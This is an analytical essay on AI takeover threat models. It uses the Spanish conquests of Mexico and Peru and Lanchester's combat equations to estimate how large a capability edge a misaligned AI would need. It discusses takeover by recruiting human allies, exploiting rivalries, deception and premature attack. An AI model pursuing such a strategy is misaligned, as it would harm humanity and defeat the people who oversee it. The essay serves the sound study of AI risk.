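# What historical conquest force ratios imply about the capability edge an AI would need to take over

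## Two conquests and the terms needed to compare them with AI

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. By August 1521, he and a much larger force of indigenous allies had brought down the Aztec Empire. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro led 168 men into the Inca Empire, in the Andes, and captured its ruler. These were the two largest states in the Americas, and both came under Spanish rule. Historians have long argued over how so few invaders managed it. More recently, some writers on AI risk have used the conquests to judge how much more capable than people an AI system would have to be to overpower humanity.

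An AI system that turned against the people running it would begin with a tiny share of the world's money, machines and weapons, inside a society of billions. Cortés and Pizarro also began with very little, inside societies of millions. Daniel Kokotajlo set out this comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, and much of the later discussion concerns whether the parallel holds.

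### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The cities of Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan jointly ruled the Aztec Empire. They took tribute from the towns they had conquered and mostly left the local rulers in place. Tenochtitlan, the strongest, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants, according to Kokotajlo.

Cortés had no permission to conquer the Aztec Empire. Diego Velázquez, the Spanish governor of Cuba, had told him to explore and trade, and wanted the glory of any conquest for himself. Cortés landed near Veracruz on 22 April 1519 and later scuttled his ships so that the men still loyal to Velázquez could not sail home. He knew almost nothing about the country. *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, by the journalist Joshua Rapp Learn, draws on the archaeologist David Carballo to show how heavily the Spaniards relied on local advice from the first weeks. Malintzin, an enslaved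 woman whom the Maya had given to Cortés, spoke the courtly form of Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and translated it into Maya. A shipwrecked Spaniard who had lived among the Maya then translated her words into Spanish. The Totonacs, a coastal people who resented the Aztec tax collectors, used these two interpreters to tell Cortés about Tlaxcala, an independent inland state and an old enemy of the Aztecs.

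The Tlaxcalans first tried to destroy Cortés. They fought the Spaniards for about 20 days, then made a truce and joined them, with 10,000 to 20,000 warriors in Learn's account. (Kokotajlo's essay mistakenly puts this alliance a year later, after the Spaniards had lost the capital.) The allies sacked the city of Cholula and massacred thousands of people there. On 8 November 1519 they entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, where the emperor, Moctezuma II, received them as guests. Cortés took him prisoner, but exactly when is uncertain, since some modern scholars doubt the early date Cortés gave.

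The Spaniards stayed for about eight months. In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent a second expedition, roughly twice the size of the first, to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with part of his force, attacked the newcomers by surprise at night and persuaded most of the survivors to join him. While he was away, the garrison in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people revolted. Moctezuma died in the fighting, killed by a stone-throwing crowd according to Spanish sources and by the Spaniards according to Aztec ones. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans broke out along the causeways across the lake and lost hundreds of men on the way.

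The campaign could have ended there, but Tlaxcala took the survivors in. Over the following months, Cortés and his allies fought or bargained their way back around the lake, city by city, during a smallpox epidemic that killed Moctezuma's successor. Texcoco, one of the three ruling cities, switched sides and gave them a harbour, from which they launched 13 small warships armed with cannon. The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, and Cuauhtémoc, the last emperor, surrendered on 13 August.

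### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Unlike Cortés, Pizarro had a royal commission that made him governor for life of a country he had seen only from the coast. He sailed from Panama in January 1531 and spent more than a year and a half fighting and recruiting his way south before he turned inland. His secretary, Francisco de Xeres, went with him and published a narrative in Seville in 1534. It was the most influential of the early accounts, according to Brown University's *Francisco Xérez, Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú*. An English translation is the first text in *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, by Xeres, Astete and colleagues.

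The secretary's figures for the size of Pizarro's force are inconsistent. He first counts 67 horsemen and 110 foot soldiers. Pizarro then offered land and native labourers to anyone who preferred to return to the settlement on the coast, and five horsemen and four foot soldiers accepted. That leaves 168 men, the number most people now quote, but the secretary's next line gives 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers, which makes 164. Three of the men had guns and 20 had crossbows.

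On 15 November 1532 they reached Cajamarca, a highland town. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war and was camped outside the town with an army. The next day Pizarro invited him into the town square and hid his own men in the buildings around it. Atahualpa came in a litter and left most of his armed men behind. A friar walked up, told him through an interpreter to make friends with the Christians, and handed him a religious book, which Atahualpa threw to the ground. Pizarro then pushed through the attendants and seized him by the arm while the guns fired and the horsemen charged. Xeres and colleagues report 2,000 dead and more than 3,000 prisoners, and say the whole affair lasted about half an hour. The only Spanish injuries they record are a slight wound to Pizarro's hand and another to a horse.

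Atahualpa offered to ransom his life by filling a room 22 feet by 17 with gold, to a line about one and a half times the height of a man, and then twice over with silver. He went on giving orders from captivity, and the chiefs who came to see him kissed his hands and feet. The gold arrived and came to more than 1.3 million pesos after refining, according to Pedro Sancho's *An Account of the Conquest of Peru*. The Spaniards still executed him in July 1533.

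With reinforcements from Panama and many Andean allies, Pizarro marched on the capital, Cuzco, and took it in November 1533. He ruled through Atahualpa's half-brother Manco Inca, whom he expected to be a puppet. In 1536 Manco escaped, raised an army and besieged Cuzco for ten months. Kokotajlo recounts that Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But they could not retake the city, and Manco withdrew as his followers lost heart. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves and did not fully control the region until 1572.

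### Six terms

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The closest human counterpart in these events is Cortés in his dealings with Velázquez. Velázquez, the governor, equipped Cortés as his agent for one job, but Cortés used the equipment for another. By the time Velázquez tried to recall him, Cortés was strong enough to defeat the men sent to bring him back.

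In a *takeover*, an actor gains control of a society and the society can no longer reverse it. This can happen through force, alliance, deception or a mixture, and Pizarro used all of them. Because the control must be irreversible, neither takeover was complete when Atahualpa was captured or when Tenochtitlan surrendered. Manco still had a real chance of reversing Spanish control four years after Atahualpa's capture. In Mexico, Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) points out that only about 1,000 Spaniards were present at the end of the siege, that Texcoco and Tlaxcala were then the powers best placed to dominate the region, and that campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years.

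The *core force* is the invading group itself, such as the 500 or so Spaniards who landed with Cortés or, in the AI case, the running copies of the system. An *allied contingent* consists of local people who fight or work alongside the core force, for their own reasons or under pressure. The standard example is the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to get rid of the Aztecs and strengthen their own state. According to Learn, they probably saw the Spaniards as another regional power that might help. An allied contingent can also leave. In late June 1521, the defenders of Tenochtitlan captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and killed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allied besiegers then went home to their fields, but they came back in July, when the siege was going better.

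*Edge* means how much more one unit of a side's force achieves than one unit of the other side's, whether because of weapons, skill, information or organisation. At Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards killed some 2,000 people, about twelve each, and none of the Spaniards was killed. With soldiers as the unit, the apparent edge is enormous mostly because the Spaniards ambushed people who had come to the square for a ceremony. Xeres and colleagues report that none of those people raised a weapon against a Spaniard. The Tlaxcalans in 1519 were armed and came out to fight, and a similar small force with steel, guns and horses got a truce from them after three weeks. An edge therefore applies to a particular kind of encounter, and no single number describes the Spaniards' edge in all of them.

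The last term, the *force ratio*, is the size of one side divided by the size of the other. It sounds like the simplest of the six terms, but it causes the most problems.

### One ambush, four ratios

The force ratio at Cajamarca depends mostly on who counts as an opponent, since the Spanish count hardly changes, at 168 men (or 164).

The narrowest count includes only the men Atahualpa brought into the square. Pizarro's brother Hernando wrote in a 1533 letter, reprinted in History Weblog's *Pizarro Ambushes Incan Emperor* (2012), that there were five or six thousand of them, unarmed except for small darts and slings under their shirts. A wider count includes the army camped outside the town. The secretary thought it had upwards of 30,000 men, and some of his companions who had seen armies in the field guessed more than 40,000. A still wider count adds another 40,000 men whom Atahualpa had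 sent under two generals to capture Cuzco. They were weeks away, and most had already gone home with their spoils, but he could in principle have recalled them.

Kokotajlo puts the Aztec Empire's population at "several million" and describes the Inca Empire as much bigger. The figure of three million used here for the Incas is therefore deliberately low and only meant to show the scale.

| Who counts as the other side | Number | For each Spaniard |
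|---|---|---|
| Attendants in the square | 5,000 to 6,000 | 30 to 36 |
| Army camped at Cajamarca | 30,000 to 40,000 | about 180 to 240 |
| That army and the one sent to Cuzco | 70,000 to 80,000 | about 420 to 480 |
| Everyone in the empire | at least 3 million | about 18,000 or more |

All four lines describe the same afternoon, and the last ratio is some 500 times the first. The arithmetic is correct in each, so a writer can make the Spaniards look superhuman by quoting the last ratio or much less impressive by quoting the first. The first ratio is suited to explaining how 168 men won a fight in a walled square. The population matters more for explaining how they came to rule the country, but that comparison also has to include all the fighting up to 1572, the Spaniards who arrived later, and the Andeans who took their side.

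The numbers are unreliable. They come from the victors, who had rewards to claim and benefited from reporting a large enemy. Pizarro told his men before the attack that "for every Christian, there were five hundred Indians". Taken literally, that means 84,000 opponents, about double the highest estimate of the camp that his secretary reported. Some modern histories put Atahualpa's army at nearly 80,000, so Pizarro may not have exaggerated by much, but a speech to frightened soldiers is poor evidence of the army's size.

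In Mexico, the number of attackers is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the Spaniards' allies are counted. For the final siege, Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, or 80 to 300 defenders for each Spaniard. But according to the Oxford University Press essay, Spaniards made up less than 1% of the besieging army. With their allies included, the two sides were roughly the same size.

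## The argument that a modest edge is enough

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 essay to rebut the rule of thumb that an AI system could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else put together. A new system in a laboratory would start so small that it would need almost magical abilities to become that strong. Kokotajlo offered the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers of the early 1500s, as counterexamples because they had nothing close to such abilities.

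### The combined-power view

The rule that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined is called the *combined-power view* here. Kokotajlo had heard it from several people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In his summary, an actor can get enough power either by starting out large, as China or the United States would, or by growing much faster than the rest of the world for a while. An AI project would have to grow that fast, which the people he was answering thought unlikely because they expected rapid AI progress to happen in many places at once.

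That is Kokotajlo's paraphrase, but both of them had discussed the question in writing in 2014, when Grace ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) covered what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for complete world domination. One estimate discussed there was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also doubted that the team could steal the rest. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize other people's.

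Grace made a similar point when another participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. She found this plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group inside it would have struggled to do the same.

Both comments fit Kokotajlo's summary fairly well, except that Christiano added a condition. He granted that a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict in the world of 2014, because nobody was prepared for one, but he would be surprised if people were still so unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Cortés and Pizarro are weak counterexamples to Christiano's version of the view, since neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had fought a European army before.

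Kokotajlo's earlier AI Impacts post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes a related position whose supporters often cited Christiano. They expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together and trading or stealing each other's technology. If one project pulled ahead, they expected the others to form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo argued that one project might still get a decisive lead, but in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he reported an important flaw in one of his key arguments. The conquest essay does not depend on that argument, because it is about whether a project would need such a large lead.

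The Spanish example probably came from Grace's reading group. Joshua Fox, a participant, had pointed out that a few hundred men conquered a large empire at least twice, which suggested that it was not a fluke. Others objected that the Spaniards had relied on hostages, disease and large numbers of local rebels. Years later, Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them.

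### Four premises

Kokotajlo does not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. The conquering force was a tiny fraction of the society it conquered.
2. Its edge in technology and diplomacy was modest.
3. That edge explains the outcome, rather than luck or local conditions.
4. An AI would have a comparable edge in comparable conditions.

Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but nothing close to their full strength, so he treats the conquests as victories of private groups over states. He concedes that claiming to represent a powerful king may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get a hearing. Cortés was partly bluffing, since the next large Spanish force to arrive had come to arrest him.

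Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish edge was modest. Spanish armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men still died and gunpowder was scarce. He then imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

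If he is right, the equipment alone does not explain the conquest. He attributes the rest to the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic cunning. In his view, they knew when they could get away with breaking their word, which outrages people would tolerate and how to win allies. He thinks they learned this from experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

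The claim that the Spaniards had an advantage in cunning is the weakest part of the case. Kokotajlo calls it a "non-expert guess" and infers it largely from the success of their plans. He also says that his conclusion is even stronger if they had no such advantage, presumably because an even smaller edge was then enough. This does not follow, because something else would then have to explain the part of their success that equipment cannot, and the obvious candidates are luck and the condition of the two empires. If either was decisive, the conquests are much weaker evidence of what a modest edge can do.

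Kokotajlo argues that the successes came too close together to be a coincidence. He adds a third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He reasoned that if Cortés and Pizarro were part of a pattern, there should be similar stories from the same period, and he went looking for one. His prediction came true, but searching for a success cannot show how many expeditions failed. Asked about failures after the talk published in June 2020 as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He did not know how many had failed in the rest of the world.

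In the last premise, Kokotajlo argues that better software for piloting drones, targeting missiles, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people might be enough for an AI to take over, and that it would not need inventions such as swarms of self-replicating nanobots. An AI would have no experience of conquest, but greater intelligence might make up for that. It might also learn about an unfamiliar world as quickly as Cortés did. Several AIs might even win while competing with each other, as the Spaniards won despite fighting among themselves. These are conjectures about AI that sixteenth-century history cannot confirm.

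### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that the combined-power view is false as a general rule. It needs no premise about AI, but it does require that the force was small and that its edge was not large enough to make up for its size. If each Spaniard had been worth 10,000 Aztecs, the 500 who landed would have been the stronger side, and the rule would have held. The cause of the victory matters much less, because even one lucky conquest refutes a claim about what every conqueror must have. A fluke would not show, however, that the rule is a bad guide in most cases.

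Even to the weak conclusion, a supporter of the combined-power view can reply that Cortés did need superior power and had acquired it by the decisive battle. In Kokotajlo's own summary, an actor can start small if it then grows much faster than everyone else. In about two years, Cortés went from 500 men to a coalition roughly the size of the army defending Tenochtitlan. The conquests do undermine Christiano's assumption that such growth would come mainly from research and production, because Cortés grew by recruiting people who already had weapons, food and a grievance.

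The strong conclusion, that a modest edge would probably be enough for an AI, needs all four premises in a stronger form. The Spaniards' edge must have contributed to their victories, and forces with a similar edge must have won fairly often, which nobody can judge from a list of three winners. The society that an AI would face must also have the conditions that made a modest edge sufficient in Mexico and Peru.

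Kokotajlo's wording in the essay is closer to the weak conclusion. He writes that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. He went further in the discussion afterwards. By then he was fairly convinced that an AI could take over the world if it surpassed our best and brightest by as much as they surpass average people. His reason was that the Spaniards' advantage over the people they conquered was surely smaller than that. Even this claim, which says "could" rather than "probably would", relies on the comparison between the Spaniards and an AI.

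### Takeover by recruitment

In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo proposed a different account of how conquest works, called the *coalition model* here. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler does this partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by offering a better *Schelling point*, an option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Atahualpa could still give orders in captivity because each chief expected the others to obey him, and whoever held him could use that authority.

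A conqueror can defeat its rivals one at a time, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. Rivals may join after a fight, as the Tlaxcalans did, or without one.

Suppose 500 people want to control a society of five million, and each success doubles the size of their coalition. They would need 13 or 14 successes, and would never have to win over or defeat a group larger than the coalition they already had. Under the combined-power view, each of the 500 would have to be worth 10,000 opponents. But after the first doubling, half the coalition would be local people without the founders' special weapons or skills, so the founders' edge matters most at the beginning, and later success depends increasingly on holding the coalition together.

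The discussion of the talk led Kokotajlo to stop measuring the edge as a multiplier between strength on paper and strength in practice. From a list of the Spaniards' equipment, he would have guessed that they could take on a force ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times their size. A commenter replied that a multiplier was the wrong tool if each conquest helps with the next. Conquest would then be more like an epidemic. Once the advantage passes some threshold, its reach depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. The commenter made a similar point about the richest people, who are not a million times smarter or harder-working than average but did well enough to stay on top of a business that could grow to the size of the world economy. Kokotajlo agreed completely and called his multiplier a "non-starter".

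The largest ratio at Cajamarca compares the Inca Empire's whole population with 168 Spaniards. If the coalition model is right, that ratio mostly reflects the size of the empire. Had the empire been twice as large, the ratio would have doubled without the 168 men being any more capable.

Other commenters questioned whether each conquest makes the next one easier. One assumed that holding new territory would use up troops and bring in few recruits. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés's army was 98% native while he was still fighting the Aztecs, and that he sent native armies against neighbouring states immediately afterwards. Someone else pointed out that these allies belonged to separate, mutually hostile peoples who wanted help against the strongest power in the region. The original sceptic concluded that conquering one area might not help with the next after all. Perhaps a newcomer finds support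 early in a war among people who already have an enemy.

A coalition could keep growing until it includes everyone if its victories create new allies, but if it only gathers the dominant power's existing enemies, growth slows once they have all joined. The sceptic also asked why no empire has covered the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that large empires are harder to hold together because of distance, language and weakening loyalty. Another participant thought that large premodern empires tended to peak at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. An AI might communicate across distances and languages much more easily, so its limit could be higher, but it would still have to keep its human allies loyal.

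The coalition model predicts that bystanders will join the rising power, while on the view described by AI Impacts they will unite against the frontrunner. The conquest of Mexico fits both, because Tenochtitlan was the frontrunner and the Spaniards looked small beside it. An AI could benefit in the same way only while enough people feared some human rival more than they feared the AI.

### Predictions before the history books

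Kokotajlo wrote the essay after reading encyclopedia articles. When it attracted attention, he decided to read William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests, some 1,400 pages in all. He published predictions about what he would conclude, most of them with a probability, and later graded them himself. These are the main ones:

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict after reading |
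|---|---|---|
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| Disease also helped the Spaniards to keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés knew much more than Aztec leaders about earlier contacts between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably, but less clearly than he had expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
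| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Armour mattered most in Mexico, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first, and ships may have belonged near the top |
| Pizarro's strategy drew on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes, Pizarro had even interviewed him |
| The Incas had not heard of the Aztecs' defeat | 50% | Yes |
| Inca rulers made at least three serious mistakes that knowledge of Mexico would have prevented | None given | Yes |

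Writing these predictions down in advance was good practice, and most came out in his favour. But he graded them himself, and several of the questions were too vague for a clear answer. The prediction about diplomatic cunning matters most, because he had added cunning to explain what weapons could not, but after 1,400 pages he could not say whether the Aztecs had been at a disadvantage in it.

The first prediction was also easy to meet. A 10% chance of winning without the epidemic is enough to call such conquests "occasionally possible", but it would not support a claim that an AI with a similar edge would probably succeed.

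One commenter warned that Prescott had worked without much of the documentary evidence now available, and recommended modern histories. Critics had also argued that Kokotajlo underrated disease, and he had responded by adding a caveat that limited the essay's claim to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct.

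### Other tests and an early attack

Some writers think an AI could pass the harder test. In the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could win against "the combined forces of the entire world", meaning it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. If he is right, the danger does not depend on Cortés being a good precedent, but the AI would have to be far more powerful than one that relied on recruiting allies.

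Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies a version of the combined-power test to economies. It explores whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all other countries combined and gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. The essay describes its conclusions as tentative, and a country would start with a much larger share of the world's resources than a misaligned AI in a laboratory.

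Competition could also lead an AI to attack before it had enough of an edge to win. Cortés had reason to hurry because another European might have reached the Aztec Empire first. An AI that expected a stronger rival soon might likewise attack despite poor odds rather than lose its chance. People might then defeat the first attempt, as the Aztecs nearly did when they drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. An AI might therefore first try to take over with a considerably smaller edge than it needs to win.

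## How a force ratio is turned into a required edge

The *required edge* is the smallest edge with which a smaller force would still defeat a larger one. It depends on how the two sides fight as well as on their relative size, so calculating it for a force outnumbered 200 to 1 requires a model of fighting. The best-known models come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them in 1914.

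### Lanchester's two laws

The *linear law* describes fights in which a larger army cannot use all its numbers at once. Suppose two armies with swords meet in a pass wide enough for 50 men. Fifty men on each side fight while everyone else waits behind them. Let $S$ be the size of the small force, $D$ the number of defenders, $F$ the number of duels going on at any moment, $k$ the rate at which a defender kills his opponent, and $e$ the small force's edge, so that each of its soldiers kills at the rate $ek$. The two armies then shrink at these rates:

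$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -kF, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -ekF$$

The defenders lose $e$ men for every man the small force loses, so $eS - D$ stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, the defenders run out of men first. The small force therefore wins if $e$ is greater than $D/S$, so the required edge equals the force ratio.

The same result holds for gunners who shell an area without seeing their targets. The larger army fires more shells, but it also has more people in the area for the other side's shells to hit, and the two effects cancel out.

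The *square law* applies when everyone can aim at an individual enemy and switch to a new target after each kill. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -kD, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -ekS$$

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) divides one equation by the other and integrates, which shows that $eS^2 - D^2$ stays constant. The small force wins if $e$ is greater than $(D/S)^2$. The ratio is squared because a soldier outnumbered 200 to one has 200 people shooting at him, so he survives a two-hundredth as long as he would against one opponent, and he has to kill 200 people in that time.

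Numbers make up for skill much better under the square law than under the linear law, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) emphasises. To match opponents who are four times as effective, an army needs four times as many soldiers under the linear law but only twice as many under the square law.

These are break-even values, so the smaller army needs a slightly larger edge to win. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that when the smaller army has exactly the square-law edge, both armies dwindle to nothing.

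Lanchester gave an example in which either of two forces could win, depending on the range. A hundred men with machine guns face 1,200 riflemen, and each machine gun does as much damage as 16 rifles. At long range, both sides fire at an area, so the linear law applies and the gunners win because their edge of 16 exceeds the riflemen's 12-to-1 advantage in numbers. If the riflemen advance until they can aim at individual gunners, losing half their men on the way, they outnumber the gunners only six to one. But the gunners now need an edge of 36, the square of six, so the riflemen win.

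### 500 against 100,000

Cortés landed with about 500 Spaniards. A figure of 100,000 Aztec warriors at the final siege, a round number near the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, gives a force ratio of 200. The required edge is then 200 under the linear law and 40,000 under the square law.

Both numbers apply to a battle that never took place, in which 500 Spaniards fought 100,000 Aztecs alone until one side was dead, so neither measures how superior the Spaniards actually were. A required edge is the edge a side needs to win under a particular model. We can infer from a victory that the winner had at least that edge only if the fighting followed that model. The 200-fold gap between the two numbers comes from the equations, since the Spaniards' weapons and skill were the same in both cases.

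The real fighting mixed the conditions of the two laws. Men with swords on a causeway fought in conditions close to those of the linear law, while archers and slingers in the open could concentrate on a few targets, as the square law assumes. Both laws leave out surrender, panic and luck. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) criticises them as extremely deterministic, because under them the side that starts ahead always wins.

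A few very effective soldiers might do better than the square law suggests, even in the open. MacKay considers a small force surrounded by so many targets that its members can always find one, while most of the larger force cannot get into the fight. The early stages then depend on whether the small force's edge is well above the plain force ratio. Under MacKay's equations, 500 soldiers with an edge of 1,000, far below the 40,000 the square law requires, would reduce a force of 100,000 to about 8,000 by the time half of the 500 were dead. He warns that ordinary aimed fire takes over as the crowd thins out, and that the small force may still lose.

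The combined-power view uses the arithmetic of the linear law. Under the square law, the 500 people facing five million in the earlier example would each have to be worth 100 million opponents instead of 10,000. The view is therefore far from the most demanding model, and a critic who wants to show that a smaller edge can be enough has to change something other than the equation.

### Twenty opponents in turn

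Now suppose that the 100,000 belong to 20 independent states with 5,000 fighters each, instead of fighting as a single army, and that the 500 fight one state at a time. MacKay shows that under the square law, splitting an army into $N$ equal parts and fighting them in turn divides its strength by $N$, so the required edge falls from 40,000 to 2,000. Under the linear law, the required edge stays at 200 because the 500 still have to win the same number of duels.

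The coalition model adds recruits. Suppose 3,000 people from each defeated polity join the winner and fight exactly as well as their opponents, so only the original 500 have an edge. Suppose also, for now, that the winner has no losses.

| Fight | Winner's force beforehand | Edge the 500 need, linear law | Edge the 500 need, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Second | 500 and 3,000 allies | 4 | about 8 |
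| Third | 500 and 6,000 allies | none | none |

In the second fight under the linear law, the allies match 3,000 of the 5,000 opponents, which leaves four opponents for each of the 500 members of the core force. In the third fight, the allies alone outnumber the enemy. The square-law column uses MacKay's formula for mixed forces, which multiplies a force's total numbers by the sum of its members' effectiveness. The required edge drops steeply in that column because the allies also draw fire that would otherwise hit the 500.

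Under the linear law, an edge of 10 is therefore enough for the whole campaign, compared with 200 against a united enemy. In this version, the required edge would be the same without recruits, because 500 people who took no losses could beat the 20 polities one at a time, with each fight the same as the first. The reduction depends mostly on the assumption that the winner has no losses, so that is the assumption to vary.

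Suppose each polity gives up after losing 2,000 of its fighters. Under the linear law, the winner also loses the equivalent of 2,000 local fighters. With an edge of 10, 200 of the original 500 would die in the first victory. If 3,000 of the defeated join, the coalition still ends up stronger than before, but if only 1,000 join, it gets weaker with every victory. The table gives the edge the core force needs at the start to be stronger than each successive opponent.

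| Recruits after each victory | Required edge with 20 polities | Required edge with 40 polities |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 88 |
| None | 86 | 166 |

The threshold is 2,000 recruits, which exactly replace the losses. At or above it, the required edge depends only on the first opponent, so a society of 40 polities is no harder to conquer than one of 20. Below it, doubling the number of polities nearly doubles the required edge. In the coalition model, a conqueror with a modest edge can therefore take over a very large society, but only if people join at least as fast as the fighting uses up the conqueror's strength.

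The calculation also favours the conqueror by assuming that the polities fight one at a time, no ally leaves, and the core force's edge never shrinks. The first of these assumptions may be the most important. If the other 19 polities united after the first defeat, the 500 and their first 3,000 allies would face 95,000 people, and the required edge would rise to 184 even without counting losses.

A conqueror who can choose whom to fight first may need an edge even smaller than 10. In the earlier example of 500 people whose coalition doubles with every success, no opponent is ever larger than the coalition, so any edge above 1 is enough under the linear law.

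### What remains of the multiplier

Kokotajlo's on-paper guess of ten seems to leave a factor of about 1,000 unexplained, given the 10,000-fold size of the empires. Part of the difference arises because the ten refers to an opposing force and the 10,000 to an empire's whole population. Most of the rest could come from fighting in stages. With 2,000 or more recruits after each victory, an edge of 10 is enough against 20 polities. It would also be enough against 1,000 polities, which together would have 10,000 times as many fighters as the core force.

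The match with his guess of ten is a coincidence that depends on the first opponent having 5,000 fighters. If it had 20,000, the core force would need an edge of 40. Still, the example shows how someone could judge the Spaniards' equipment correctly and be badly wrong about how much they could conquer.

The commenter who compared conquest to an epidemic also predicted that the richest people in a world 1,000 times bigger would be roughly 1,000 times richer. The first two rows of the table fit this prediction, but the last two don't, because in those cases the conqueror runs out of strength unless the initial edge grows with the size of the society.

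Kokotajlo probably should not have abandoned his multiplier entirely. It is the right way to judge whether a small force would survive its first serious fight, when it has few or no allies, although it is the wrong way to predict how large an empire that force could conquer. The first fight matters because a force that loses it has no chance to recruit allies.

### Lanchester's laws on real battlefields

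This arithmetic depends on laws that have a poor record against real battles. The best result comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a recent reanalysis of that battle in which the square law scored 0.99 and the linear law scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Because this is only one battle and both laws fit it well, it is weak evidence for either.

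Lanchester's laws have fitted larger battles less well. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) used daily records from the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943 and the German winter offensive of 1944. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. Lucas and Turkes concluded that the choice of law did not matter, since each gave about the same result with the right coefficients. That is true for describing a battle afterwards, but it doesn't help us choose between a required edge of 200 and one of 40,000, because the calculation is supposed to find the coefficients.

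MacKay describes a more flexible model that estimates the exponent from data, where the linear law sets it at 1 and the square law at 2. The estimates vary widely between battles. One analysis he cites, covering a range of battles, implies an exponent of 0.7. For 500 against 100,000, that would give a required edge of about 41, well below even the linear law's 200. The figure of 41 isn't a reliable estimate either, but the difference shows how much the required edge depends on an exponent that the evidence doesn't settle.

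The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests of the equations against ground combat data, all done since 1975. None established the square law, and the institute's director, Christopher Lawrence, says that none really established the linear law. He calls the tests separate and independent, which slightly overstates their independence, because seven of them concern only Kursk, the Ardennes or both, and all nine relied on data his institute had developed. The list starts too late to include the original Iwo Jima study, from 1954.

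Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that they did not follow a square law either, although Lanchester thought that naval and air battles came closer to his assumptions than land battles did. They did find a consistent difference between attack and defence, which neither of Lanchester's basic equations includes.

In partial defence, MacKay suggests that a law might hold in each of the small engagements that usually make up a large battle, yet fail to describe the battle as a whole. The physicist Janice Fain had already tested something close to this in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977). She chose 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943 and 1944, most of them two or three days long, and expected a better fit than earlier researchers had found for larger battles, but did not get one with the standard method. Taken literally, her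 results would mean that troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties, the same odd result that an earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 had produced.

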